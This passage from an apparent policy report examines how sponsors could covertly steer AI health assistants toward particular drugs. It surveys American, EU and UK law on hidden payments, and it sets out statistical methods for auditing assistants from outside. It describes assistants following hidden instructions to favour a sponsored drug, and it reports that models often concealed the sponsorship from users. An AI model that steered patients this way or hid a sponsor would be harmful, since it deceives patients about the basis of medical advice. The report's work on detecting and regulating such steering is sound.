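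A doctor could weaken steering without stopping it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sponsor's intervention leads an assistant to recommend drug A to 100 more patients in every 1,000. Half of them ask their doctor for A, and half of those doctors agree when they would otherwise have chosen another acceptable drug. This adds 25 prescriptions, a rise of 2.5 percentage points instead of 10.

Two experiments had different results on how well doctors resist bad advice from an assistant they use themselves. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI worked through invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In the study behind Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, convincing explanations of wrong answers cut laypeople's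 diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. Both experiments tested mistakes that a good doctor could catch, but an assistant can steer doctors among acceptable drugs without making a mistake.

Insurers can also block a steered choice. If a patient's plan covers B but not A, the patient may decide against A at the pharmacy because of its price. If the plan covers both, it offers little protection. Loyalty to a familiar product can also protect patients, because someone who has done well on B for years has a good reason to stay with it. Steering should therefore matter most when someone starts treatment. A sponsor could place a high value on steering new patients, since loyalty may then keep them on A for years.

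### What a useful label would contain

A "Sponsored" label beside medicine A shows patients that someone paid to promote it, but they can still assume that the descriptions of medicines B, C and D are impartial. In the bookshop, the sponsor also influenced the descriptions of rival books, which had no label. A label would therefore have to cover the whole steered answer.

Judging by the policy experiment, the most promising label would disclose the instruction given to the assistant. It could read, "The maker of A pays us, and we told this assistant to favour A. B, C and D may also suit you." A patient who reads this knows that the advice is tilted towards A and which alternatives to ask about. If the sponsor had instead paid for a better position in the search results, the label would have to disclose that. An advertisement that the model never sees needs only an ordinary advertising label.

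A label can describe a sponsor's influence on the system, but even an honest deployer could not tell a particular patient whether the sponsor had changed their answer. If sponsorship raises A's share of recommendations from 35% to 45%, then 35 of every 45 recommendations of A would have occurred anyway, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other ten. Some patients for whom A is the best choice might therefore reject it because the label makes them suspicious. This drawback of labelling is a better reason to remove the influence than to hide it.

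The label would also have to come from the deployer's software, because the models in the drug advertisement study mentioned the advertisement in fewer than a third of their written answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a disclosure depends on what the deployer reports and can itself mislead, so they want it to be binding and open to audit. After reading the instructions, their participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign, so companies that expect the same reaction from patients will prefer the vaguer label.

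## What disclosure and advertising law requires

Whether a company may choose the vaguer label depends on what it sells and where its users live. Most of the relevant laws predate health chatbots, but several clearly cover payments for recommendations. Those laws are weaker when the deployer receives no money, or when the sponsored drug is an acceptable choice anyway.

The differences show up in four cases. In the first, the maker of medicine A buys a labelled advertisement beside the answer. In the second, it secretly pays the deployer to have the assistant recommend A more often. In the third, it publishes web pages that the assistant retrieves, without paying the deployer. In the fourth, a supplement seller or clinic does any of these things, and most drug advertising law does not apply.

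### American rules on drug advertising

The main American rule binds drug companies, not the websites and apps that carry their advertisements. Under section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company may not sell a prescription drug unless the drug's advertisements include its established name, its ingredients and a summary of its effectiveness, side effects and contraindications (reasons not to take it). This applies to every advertisement that the drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes someone else to issue. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations also require a fair balance between benefits and risks, and they forbid claims without substantial evidence that one drug is safer or more effective than another.

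A labelled advertisement for A therefore needs risk information, and if it has none, the FDA would pursue the maker of A. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, explains in a 2026 petition to the FDA that the agency rarely sees an advertisement in advance, because companies usually submit it on the day it first runs. The agency can then send a letter, require a corrective advertisement or go to court. Between 2017 and 2023, the responsible office sent 40 warning letters, seven of them about sponsored posts on social media. It has sent more letters since announcing a crackdown in September 2025.

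If the maker of A secretly pays the deployer, the FDA would have to decide whether the maker caused the assistant's answer. In draft guidance from 2014, the FDA proposed holding a company responsible for promotion on someone else's site if the company has any control or influence over that promotion, but not if it only gives money, for example through an unrestricted grant. Paying for a line in the system prompt looks like influence, while contributing to the assistant's running costs does not, even if the deployer can guess what the donor would like. The draft isn't binding, and Public Citizen calls the FDA's 2014 drafts on internet advertising vague.

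Even if the answer counts as an advertisement for A, the drug rules do not require the maker to reveal that it paid. An assistant that recommends A, describes its risks fairly and mentions only approved uses could comply with these rules while hiding the sponsor.

The maker's own web pages about drug A are promotional material and must also balance benefits and risks. But retrieval may give the model only the paragraph on benefits, even though the maker published it with the one on risks. The maker doesn't have to correct the resulting answer. FDA draft guidance, revised in 2024, allows companies to correct other people's misinformation about their drugs but doesn't require them to. The drug advertising rules don't cover a page that describes a disease without naming or hinting at a drug.

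### Hidden payment as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more direct power over hidden payments. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive commercial practices and applies to the deployer as well as the sponsor. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Most patients would presumably want to know that the maker of A had paid for the recommendation.

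The FTC has brought a very similar case outside medicine. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, presented its rankings as objective but, according to the FTC's complaint, sold lenders higher positions and star ratings. The company settled in 2020 for $350,000.

In its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, the FTC gives the example of a headphone review site that accepts money for higher rankings. It considers the rankings deceptive even if the site never claims to be independent, and the manufacturers that pay can also be liable. A notice that the site receives money from manufacturers is not enough, because the payments determine the order. By the same reasoning, a deployer could not protect itself with a line about "commercial partners" in its terms of service. The example doesn't settle whether a label disclosing the instruction to favour A would be enough.

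The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5, so the agency would still have to prove deception in each case. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone, but it can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation under a separate rule on reviews, in force since October 2024. That rule forbids a business from presenting a website or organisation it controls as an independent source of reviews or opinions about products that include its own. A clinic group that advertised its assistant as independent might break the rule, though nobody has tested whether a chatbot's answers count as reviews or opinions. If the assistant carried the group's name and was not presented as independent, the rule would probably not apply.

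A 2025 Utah law specifically regulates chatbots, but it covers only mental health chatbots and users in Utah. These chatbots may not advertise a specific product in a conversation unless they clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. The rule applies both when a sponsor secretly pays for a recommendation and when a chatbot recommends its own company's clinic.

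The FTC is also the main regulator of advertising for supplements, over-the-counter drugs and most devices. Under a long-standing agreement between the agencies, the FDA oversees supplement labels and prescription drug advertising. The FTC expects competent and reliable scientific evidence for health claims. If a supplement seller pays an AI company to have its assistant say that the seller's capsules improve sleep, both companies may be held responsible for the claim as well as for hiding the payment. False claims are a bigger risk with supplements than with prescription drugs because supplements generally don't need FDA approval before they are sold.

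If an assistant draws on a seller's web pages and the seller has not paid the deployer, the deployer has no payment to disclose. The seller can still break the law by hiring writers who pose as independent reviewers. But if the seller publishes the pages under its own name and the assistant repeats their claims without naming the source, it is hard to identify anyone who deliberately deceived the patient.

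### What the current investigations cover

The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI companies does not appear to concern paid recommendations. Curi (2026) broke the news of its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) lists what the demands reportedly cover: security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials are the companies' own promotion, but they could matter indirectly, because a company that falsely promised that advertisers never influence its answers would be deceiving its customers.

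In September 2025, the FTC asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' engagement and how they use disclosures and advertising. That inquiry focuses on children, not on health products. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on its advertising and on how it keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026). State consumer laws generally forbid deception too, so the states could act on a secret payment even if the FTC did not. Senator Markey's office (2026) also warned OpenAI in a January letter that advertising in ChatGPT could deceive users and exploit their emotional connection with the chatbot.

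### Kickbacks and the payments database

Paying for a drug recommendation can also be a crime. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully pay or accept anything of value for recommending a product that Medicare, Medicaid or another federal health programme may pay for. Both the sponsor and the deployer can be prosecuted, and the maximum prison sentence is ten years. Prosecutors, who used the law against Practice Fusion, do not have to prove that the payment changed which drug any patient received. Disclosing the payment is not a defence either, so a deployer that openly sold its recommendations could still be breaking this law.

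The anti-kickback statute is harder to apply to advertising. Drug makers pay television channels to promote medicines that Medicare buys, and nobody treats this as a kickback. In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a man who sold orthopaedic braces and paid marketing firms to find customers. The marketers sent prescription forms to the patients' doctors, who were free to refuse and often did. A company that deploys an AI assistant for patients could argue that it, too, only advertises, because a doctor decides whether to prescribe. That argument would be weaker for an assistant that advises doctors or presents its answers as impartial medical advice.

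The government can also use the False Claims Act to recover what it spent on prescriptions "resulting from" a kickback. Several appeals courts, most recently in *United States v. Regeneron Pharmaceuticals* (2025), require proof that the prescription would not have occurred without the payment, though another court accepts a looser link. The stricter test favours sponsors whose influence is widespread but slight, because a small effect might never meet it. Suppose sponsorship raises the share of recommendations that go to the sponsor's drug from 35% to 45%. Only 22% of the recommendations for that drug (10 in 45) are then due to the sponsorship, but a civil claim requires a probability above 50%. On these figures alone, the sponsor would have to raise the drug's share above 70% before any given recommendation for it was probably due to the payment. The criminal statute has no such threshold,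 and the government can try other legal theories under the False Claims Act.

Most supplements and cosmetic treatments fall outside the Anti-Kickback Statute because federal programmes do not pay for them, but the statute does cover clinics that treat Medicare patients. A company that favours its own clinic may also fall outside it because it pays nobody else for the recommendation, though some states have their own kickback laws.

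Open Payments, a public federal database, would not reveal most of these deals. Makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies must report what they pay to doctors, teaching hospitals and, since 2021, certain other clinicians such as nurse practitioners. They don't have to report payments to software companies unless they cause the company to pass the money on to one of those recipients. Purdue therefore would not have had to report its $959,700 for the opioid alert as a payment to Practice Fusion. A drug maker that paid a teaching hospital to adjust the hospital's own assistant would have to report the payment, which could matter as more hospitals build assistants, although the entry might reveal little about the payment's purpose.

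### American rules for clinical software

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, and its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains which software is exempt. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as patient records, studies or guidelines. It must support the decisions of a health professional, and that professional must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation.

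None of the conditions concerns who paid for the software. A doctor could check the real trials behind a recommendation of A, as the law intends, and learn nothing about the sponsor. The 2026 guidance also relaxes the FDA's earlier position on software that gives a single recommendation, but only where just one option is clinically appropriate. An assistant that named only A when B, C and D would also suit the patient should not benefit from this change, and one that listed all four with A at the top probably would not need it. Assistants for patients cannot use the exemption because they do not advise a professional, but the FDA may not treat them as devices if they offer only general information.

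Another set of federal rules does require disclosure of funding, though the government is about to remove at least part of those rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software has had to make available 31 facts about each predictive tool, including who built it and who paid for it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). An assistant built on a language model would probably count as a predictive tool, because it bases recommendations on patterns in training data. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) includes a shorter list for alerts based on clinical guidelines, the kind Practice Fusion sold. The developer must provide a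 citation for the guideline, its own name and the source of funding.

Under that rule, an accurate entry for the opioid alert would have named Purdue. But the rule covers only funding for the tool's development, so a sponsor that later paid to change a finished assistant might not appear. The software has to show the information to "a limited set of identified users" but doesn't have to show it to patients. The developer of the record software has to fill in the information only for tools it supplies as part of its own product, so this requirement might not cover an outside assistant that a hospital connects to its records.

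ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026 and removes the disclosure requirements for predictive tools from 28 December. It is less clear whether the rule also removes them for guideline-based alerts. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the disclosure paragraphs in full among the deletions, which would cover both kinds of tool, but describes this as a change to predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic also mentions only predictive tools.

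ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that producing it discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for anti-discrimination law. A large majority of commenters opposed the plan. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety, not doctors treating patients. That is a good answer for sponsorship, because a purchasing committee that learned who funded a product could refuse it or ask to see the contract, while a doctor seeing one patient could do little with the funder's name. The FDA's exemption doesn't fill the gap either, since it requires no disclosure of funding. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and could add a question about payments made after the tool was finished.

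### The European Union

In the EU, Directive 2001/83/EC requires member states to ban advertising of prescription medicines to the public, so the advertisement for A beside a patient's answer would be illegal even if clearly labelled. Companies may advertise to people qualified to prescribe, but the advertisement must include essential product information. An advertising-funded assistant for doctors could therefore operate in the EU if it excluded the public.

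The directive defines advertising broadly, as information, canvassing or inducement designed to promote the prescription, supply, sale or consumption of a medicine. In *Damgaard* (2009), a case about a Danish journalist who had promoted a rosehip powder for joint pain, the EU's Court of Justice held that information from a third party can be advertising even if that person acts independently of the manufacturer. A deployer that accepted money to recommend A to patients would be very unlikely to succeed in arguing that only drug companies can advertise. An unpaid recommendation is different, because the deployer has no evident aim of promoting A.

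In *MSD v Merckle* (2011), the court held that a manufacturer may publish a faithful copy of a medicine's packaging and leaflet on its website, provided that only people looking for it will find it. Selecting or rewriting the information can indicate an advertising purpose. A manufacturer's article comparing A favourably with B would therefore be risky even if no chatbot ever retrieved it. The court has not decided whether anyone is advertising when the manufacturer publishes a plain copy of the leaflet and the assistant selects and rewrites the text.

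Consumer law covers hidden payment for other products. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, it is always illegal to use editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. Since May 2022, it has also always been illegal to give consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so a chatbot that answers "Which magnesium supplement is best?" with a list may well be giving search results. If it names one supplement in a paragraph of prose, the rule on editorial content may fit better, though courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is editorial content in the media. If neither rule fits, the directive's general ban on hiding commercial intent can still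 apply, but it protects only consumers, not doctors acting in their profession.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and state on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons a user is seeing it. It also bans advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, including health data. This ban would cover an advertisement chosen because of an illness the user mentioned last month, but might not cover one matched to the current question. The rules apply to paid promotion, so they probably do not cover a company that favours its own clinic without payment.

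A chatbot may not count as an online platform under the Act, which defines platforms as services that store users' information and spread it to the public. A private answer to one patient does not obviously fit that definition. The Act separately requires very large search engines, such as Google Search, to keep a public archive of advertisements. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature passed it in 2025, and by the end of that year the European Commission was assessing whether to designate the feature as a very large search engine.

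The AI Act probably covers only the more harmful cases of hidden sponsor influence. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to favour A could well be deceptive, and some patients would choose A because of it. But significant harm would be hard to show if a patient receives an acceptable medicine at a somewhat higher price. The ban is much more likely to apply if a seller steers patients from cancer treatment to a supplement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

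Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. (A 2026 amendment gives systems already on the market more time to meet the article's requirement for machine-readable marking of generated content.) The article doesn't require anyone to name a sponsor, and in the British policy experiment, telling people that they were dealing with an AI did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

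### The United Kingdom

British law resembles the EU's in the main respects. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 prohibit advertising prescription medicines to the public, and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, enforces them. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, paid promotion in editorial content is always unfair if the payment is not disclosed. Failing to disclose a payment for a better position could also be a misleading omission. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide such cases itself and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Advertising Standards Authority handles complaints about misleading or unlabelled advertisements, including those for supplements and clinics, but cannot impose fines itself. The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act are not part of British law, but British companies may have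 to follow them when they serve users in the EU.

### Proposals to change the law

The most relevant American bill is the Protecting Patients from Deceptive Drug Ads Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Roger Marshall introduced in February 2025. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Protecting Patients from Deceptive Drug Advertisements* (2025), it would let the FDA warn and then fine social media influencers and healthcare providers who make false and misleading statements about drugs they may benefit from financially. Drug makers would also have to report in Open Payments what they pay influencers and telehealth companies. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

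The reporting requirement would help more with hidden steering than the fines would. An assistant that recommends A somewhat too often may never make a false statement, but a payment from A's maker to a telehealth company that runs an assistant would appear in a public record. The requirement might still miss a deployer that offers no telehealth, so the bill would need to name AI assistants to cover modern equivalents of the opioid alert. Companies could object that more reporting costs money and would make ordinary advertising deals look suspicious. Influencers and doctors could object that the fines would have the FDA judging what they say about medicine. That objection mostly doesn't apply to the reporting requirement, which doesn't restrict what anyone says about a drug.

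Public Citizen has petitioned the FDA to ban all advertising of prescription drugs to consumers. Some defenders of this advertising say it alerts people to untreated conditions. Public Citizen replies that advertisements mostly promote expensive drugs and that better information is now easy to find. Defenders also say advertising helps patients keep taking their medicines, but Public Citizen considers the studies on this mixed. Another argument is that doctors protect patients from unsuitable drugs. In response, Public Citizen cites a 2020 review in which doctors granted between 39% and 77% of requests for a specific drug, although they considered nearly half of those prescriptions potentially inappropriate.

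The remaining objection is that the First Amendment partly protects advertising. Public Citizen replies that misleading advertising has no protection, that drug advertising is inherently misleading, and that a ban would serve substantial public interests anyway. This is the petition's weakest part. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising particular compounded drugs and ruled that the fear of people making bad decisions with truthful information could not justify it. The FDA may also lack the authority to impose a ban, because section 502(n) mainly sets out what advertisements must contain, which assumes that companies may advertise.

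A ban on advertising drugs to consumers would remove labelled drug advertisements from patients' assistants, but not from doctors'. It would do little about secret payments, many of which are already illegal, and might make them more tempting by removing the legal alternative. A rule requiring deployers to disclose any payment or ownership interest behind a recommendation would be easier to defend in court than a ban. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has given governments more freedom to require factual disclosures in advertising than to forbid advertising. Utah's law on mental health chatbots is a small example of a disclosure rule.

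The FDA's proposals concern how companies describe a drug, not who paid for a recommendation. Public Citizen reports that the agency plans to make radio and television advertisements include all the relevant risks, and that it has asked Congress for more power over unbalanced advertisements.

Disclosure would not solve every case either. Qiu and Mei argue that paid influence calls for disclosure, self-preferencing for antitrust enforcement, and manipulation by outsiders for better platform security. These categories are useful, but they overlap in health law. A patient needs to know that a recommended clinic belongs to the assistant's owner even if this harms no competitor, and a drug maker's misleading web page is a matter for the FDA as well as the deployer's engineers.

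### The four cases compared

| Case | Rules that apply | What is doubtful | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled drug advertisement beside the answer | US: legal with balanced risk information. EU and UK: illegal if aimed at the public, allowed for prescribers | Whether the drug rules also cover the answer if the model reads the advertisement; whether a chatbot is a "platform" under the Digital Services Act | US: FDA, and FTC for misleading labels. EU: national medicines authorities; national regulators and the Commission for the Digital Services Act. UK: MHRA |
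| Drug maker secretly pays the deployer | US: deception under section 5; Anti-Kickback Statute if federal programmes may pay; drug advertising rules if the maker influences the answer. EU and UK: illegal advertising to the public; undisclosed paid promotion | Whether a court sees the deployer as an advertiser or a paid recommender; whether a small effect meets the False Claims Act's causation test or the AI Act's "significant harm" | US: FTC, Department of Justice, FDA, states. EU: national medicines, consumer and AI authorities. UK: MHRA, CMA |
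| Drug maker's web content retrieved without payment | US: the maker's pages must be balanced; no posing as independent reviewers. EU and UK: no promotional pages for the public | Who is responsible when the assistant drops the risks or rewrites a lawful page | US: FDA for the pages, FTC for fake independence. EU: national medicines authorities. UK: MHRA |
| Supplement seller or clinic doing any of these | US: section 5, evidence for health claims, the rule on controlled review sites; Anti-Kickback Statute for services that federal programmes buy. EU and UK: consumer law and rules on health claims | Whether a chatbot's answer counts as an independent opinion, a search result or editorial content; how far the rules reach an owner that pays nobody | US: FTC, FDA for supplement labels, Department of Justice for kickbacks, states. EU: national consumer and food authorities. UK: CMA, Advertising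 Standards Authority |

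## Testing an assistant from the outside

Regulators can't act on a secret payment until somebody suspects one. Anyone with an account can look for grounds for suspicion by asking an assistant many questions and counting its recommendations. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), most audits of real platforms work from the outside like this, because of legal limits and because companies do not cooperate.

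### A paired test, step by step

The auditor first writes cases in which clinical guidance supports more than one medicine, such as a patient starting treatment for high blood pressure who could take medicine A, B, C or D. A doctor should check every case, because frequent recommendations of A are little evidence of sponsor influence if A is the best medicine for that patient. The patients should differ in age, other illnesses and priorities, so that the result does not depend on one unusual patient.

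The two halves of a comparison should differ only in the element under test, so the rest of the wording and the apparent identity of the person asking have to stay the same. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) cites research in which replacing a few words with inconspicuous synonyms changed how often models mentioned a brand by up to 78 percentage points. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the audit of mental health advice, models answering an open question about binge-eating disorder recommended the drug lisdexamfetamine to 92% of clinicians but only 18% of patients, perhaps partly because only the clinician's version named the diagnosis.

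The auditor asks each question several times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini three times each. They stayed logged out, used a new browser profile for every question and reshuffled the questions before each round. When they compared two ChatGPT answers to the same question, only about 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The true overlap was somewhat higher, because they counted different spellings of a name as different products.

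Next, someone codes the answers by recording which medicine each one recommends. The auditor should decide beforehand whether an answer that lists four medicines and prefers one counts for that one or for all four. Coders should not know which condition an answer came from. The last step is to compare A's share case by case:

*estimated effect = average over all cases of (A's share in one condition − A's share in the other)*

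### How many answers it takes

The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, the test gives a false alarm in one in twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. At 80% power, it detects a real change of the expected size four times out of five. If the share rises from *p₁* to *p₂* and all the answers are independent, the auditor needs:

*answers per condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

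The drug advertisements in the Mount Sinai experiment raised the advertised drug's share from 35% to 47.6%. To detect a difference of that size with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level, a test needs 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) / 0.126², or about 236, responses in each group.

| A's share rises from 35% to | Independent answers needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 47.6% | 236 |
| 45% | 373 |
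| 40% | 1,468 |
| 38% | about 4,040 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Even by the prosecutors' figures, the opioid alert led to at most one extra prescription for every 2,000 times it fired. Detecting a change that small from a baseline of 35% would take about 14 million answers per condition.

These numbers are too low if many of the answers come from the same few cases. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) had models choose between doctors' profiles and then repeated the same choices. The five models with reported results gave their most common answer in 82% to 99% of runs. Ten answers about one patient may therefore contain little more information than one.

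Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if answers to the same case are no more alike than answers to different cases, and 1 if answers to the same case are always identical. With *m* answers per case, the useful sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose an auditor asks about each of 24 cases ten times and ρ is 0.9. The factor is 9.1, so the 240 answers are worth about 26 independent ones. The auditor seems to have enough answers to detect the effect of a drug advertisement, but has only about a ninth of the independent answers needed.

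Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, avoided this mistake in an audit of shopping advice in Italy. They asked each question ten times but treated the question, not the answer, as the unit of their sample. To calculate margins of error, they repeatedly drew questions at random, each with all its answers.

Using the same cases in both conditions also helps. The assistant may recommend A 90% of the time for one patient and 5% of the time for another because of their other illnesses. Subtracting one condition's share from the other's within each case cancels out these differences between patients, and the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from how much the effect varies between cases. If the standard deviation of the within-case differences is *s* and the average effect is *d*, the auditor needs about 7.85 × *s*² / *d*² cases. With an *s* of 25 points, detecting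 a 12.6-point effect takes about 31 cases, and detecting a 3-point effect takes about 545. A weak influence will probably also vary less, and with an *s* of 10 points, the 3-point effect takes only about 87 cases. Repeating each case more times makes its share more precise, but it can't replace adding more cases.

If there is only one answer per condition, the auditor can count the pairs that disagree. *Just Ask for a Table* did this for 1,000 pairs of flight recommendations, each with one recommendation made after the user requested a comparison and one made without that request. In 465 pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight only without the request, and in 6 pairs it did so only with the request. If the request had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal.

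### Substitutes for switching the sponsor off

In those experiments, the researchers could add or remove the sponsor's text. An outsider testing a real assistant can't, because the deployer controls the system prompt and the search. If the assistant recommends A in 45% of its answers, the outsider has to estimate from other evidence what the share would be without a sponsor.

A tester can send the same questions directly to the underlying model through the developer's programming interface (API), which leaves out the deployer's instructions, sources and buttons. If the underlying model recommends A in only 35% of its answers, something in the product probably causes the gap, but it could be an ordinary part of the product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to ChatGPT and then, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to OpenAI's API. On average, only 12.0% of the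 websites shown with either answer appeared with both (14.8% for Gemini). Chance explains only part of this low overlap, since two answers from ChatGPT itself shared 26.0% of their websites. The researchers could not confirm that they were comparing the same model, because ChatGPT does not show logged-out users which model is answering. The comparison would also miss any preference the developer had trained into the model, because the API's answers would show it too.

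Rival assistants are easier to test but differ in more ways. Chen and colleagues, who studied the hospital chatbot in China, gave its patients' opening messages to six other models. They did this twice, with system prompts that gave the models different roles, a sensible precaution because a role can change the advice. But rivals can differ widely even without a sponsor. ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of the websites they showed for the same shopping question, and in about three-quarters of comparisons they shared none. A rival may also have its own sponsors or favour the same famous brand, either of which would hide the sponsor's influence.

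If the date of a sponsorship deal is known, the auditor can compare answers from before and after it, but this can be misleading if the answers were already changing. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) shows the problem with web traffic. The study tracked visits from ChatGPT to a group of web pages for 47 weeks, before and after changes meant to make the pages more visible in AI answers. By the end, the pages' relative share of visits was nearly five times its earlier average. But that share had already been growing by about 2.7% a week, and after allowing for this trend, the jump at the time of the changes was 1.8-fold. Even the smaller jump is uncertain, because the researchers found some jumps just as large when they tested dates on which nothing had happened (p = 0.16, well above the usual threshold of 0.05).

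An assistant could also start to recommend A more often because a good trial came out or the developer updated the model in the same month. Flathers and colleagues could tie only five of their 41 models to a dated version, and developers can update some of the others without notice. The auditor can reduce this problem by also tracking an assistant that has no deal, and groups of medicines in which the sponsor sells nothing. If A's share rises only where the sponsor benefits, coincidence is less likely. But the auditor must have collected answers before the deal, when they may have had no reason to do so.

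Comparing brands with the same active ingredient removes most medical reasons for a preference. It doesn't justify expecting an even split, because models already name one familiar product first nearly every time. Monaco and colleagues measured each brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name, and found that AI search engines cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. An auditor could use the same measure to check whether an assistant recommends brand A more often than equally popular brands, although there may be another innocent reason for the difference.

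Monaco and colleagues also replaced the real brand on a product page with an invented one, leaving the facts unchanged, and the models ranked the page lower. This method isolates the effect of the name, but it can't distinguish a paid preference from an unpaid one, because an instruction to favour a brand also depends on the model seeing that brand's name.

Clinical guidance is the best standard for catching harmful steering, such as an assistant that recommends strong opioids for mild pain. It is nearly useless for detecting a rise from 35% to 45% in how often an assistant recommends one of several accepted medicines, because it seldom specifies how often to recommend each one.

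Each substitute has a different weakness, so they are more convincing together. Suppose A's share is higher in the product than in the bare model, rose in the month of the deal and did not rise in a rival's product. A model update might explain one of these findings, but it would be a poor explanation for all three.

### An audit that others can repeat

Flathers and colleagues designed their audit so that others could repeat it. They wrote 19 cases in three versions, for a clinician, a relative and a patient, and paired each version with five different questions. They sent every combination to 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 answers. They gave their lists of treatments a version number and froze them before the main runs. They plan to publish the cases and code, so later auditors could run the same test on newer models.

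There were too many answers for people to code in a reasonable time, so an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed the treatments in each one and recorded whether the answer recommended each treatment, mentioned it neutrally, advised against it, or both recommended and advised against it. To check the judge, eight members of the team coded 200 answers, with two people coding each. Agreement was scored from 0, for agreement no better than chance, to 1, for perfect agreement. On whether an answer advised against a treatment, the two people scored 0.84 with each other, and the judge scored 0.83 with them. Agreement across all four categories was lower, at 0.61 between the two people and 0.67 between the judge and the people.

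The judge was thus about as reliable as a person, but the team did not check whether it could tell a preferred medicine from one that was only mentioned, which a test for steering requires. They counted neutral mentions as recommendations, so an answer that lists medicines A, B, C and D and then recommends A over the rest would count once for each. An auditor looking for steering would have to code the preferred medicine and check the judge again on that task. The human coders also saw the judge's findings highlighted in the text, which made it easier to confirm them than to spot treatments the judge had missed.

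In another part of the audit, 29 of the models scored every listed treatment from −3 to +3 for each patient. An assistant that recommended A far more often than its own scores justified would deserve a closer look. But models also show such gaps without any known sponsor. When asked about procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they recommended deep brain stimulation in 95% of answers, although they scored it −1.8 on average as an initial treatment. Most of the answers recommended it only for patients whom other treatments had not helped.

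With three repeats, a model's share for one version of a question can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the audit can't detect a ten-point change in that share. It is better suited to comparing totals across cases. Flathers and colleagues also used the developers' APIs without a system prompt. Consumer products add instructions, memory and often web search, so their answers may differ. To test a product, an auditor would have to run the same cases on the product itself and could then compare its answers with those from the API.

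### Coding errors that hide or invent steering

*Just Ask for a Table* made three errors that produced no warning when it first repeated the flight experiments from the written description. It found each error by tracing why its figures disagreed with the original study's, and corrected all three in the final version.

The AI judge's replies were limited to 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. One judge used all 64 on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software marked every answer as unclear. As a result, the models appeared to recommend the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time. When the same judge was run with a higher limit, the average for the open-weight models was 65%.

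Some models also returned their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The software read the usual field, which was empty, and stored a blank, so some sponsored recommendations never reached the judge.

The last error was in measuring disclosure. The judge received the models' private reasoning along with their answers. The reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured concealment rate was 3%, far below the rates in the original study.

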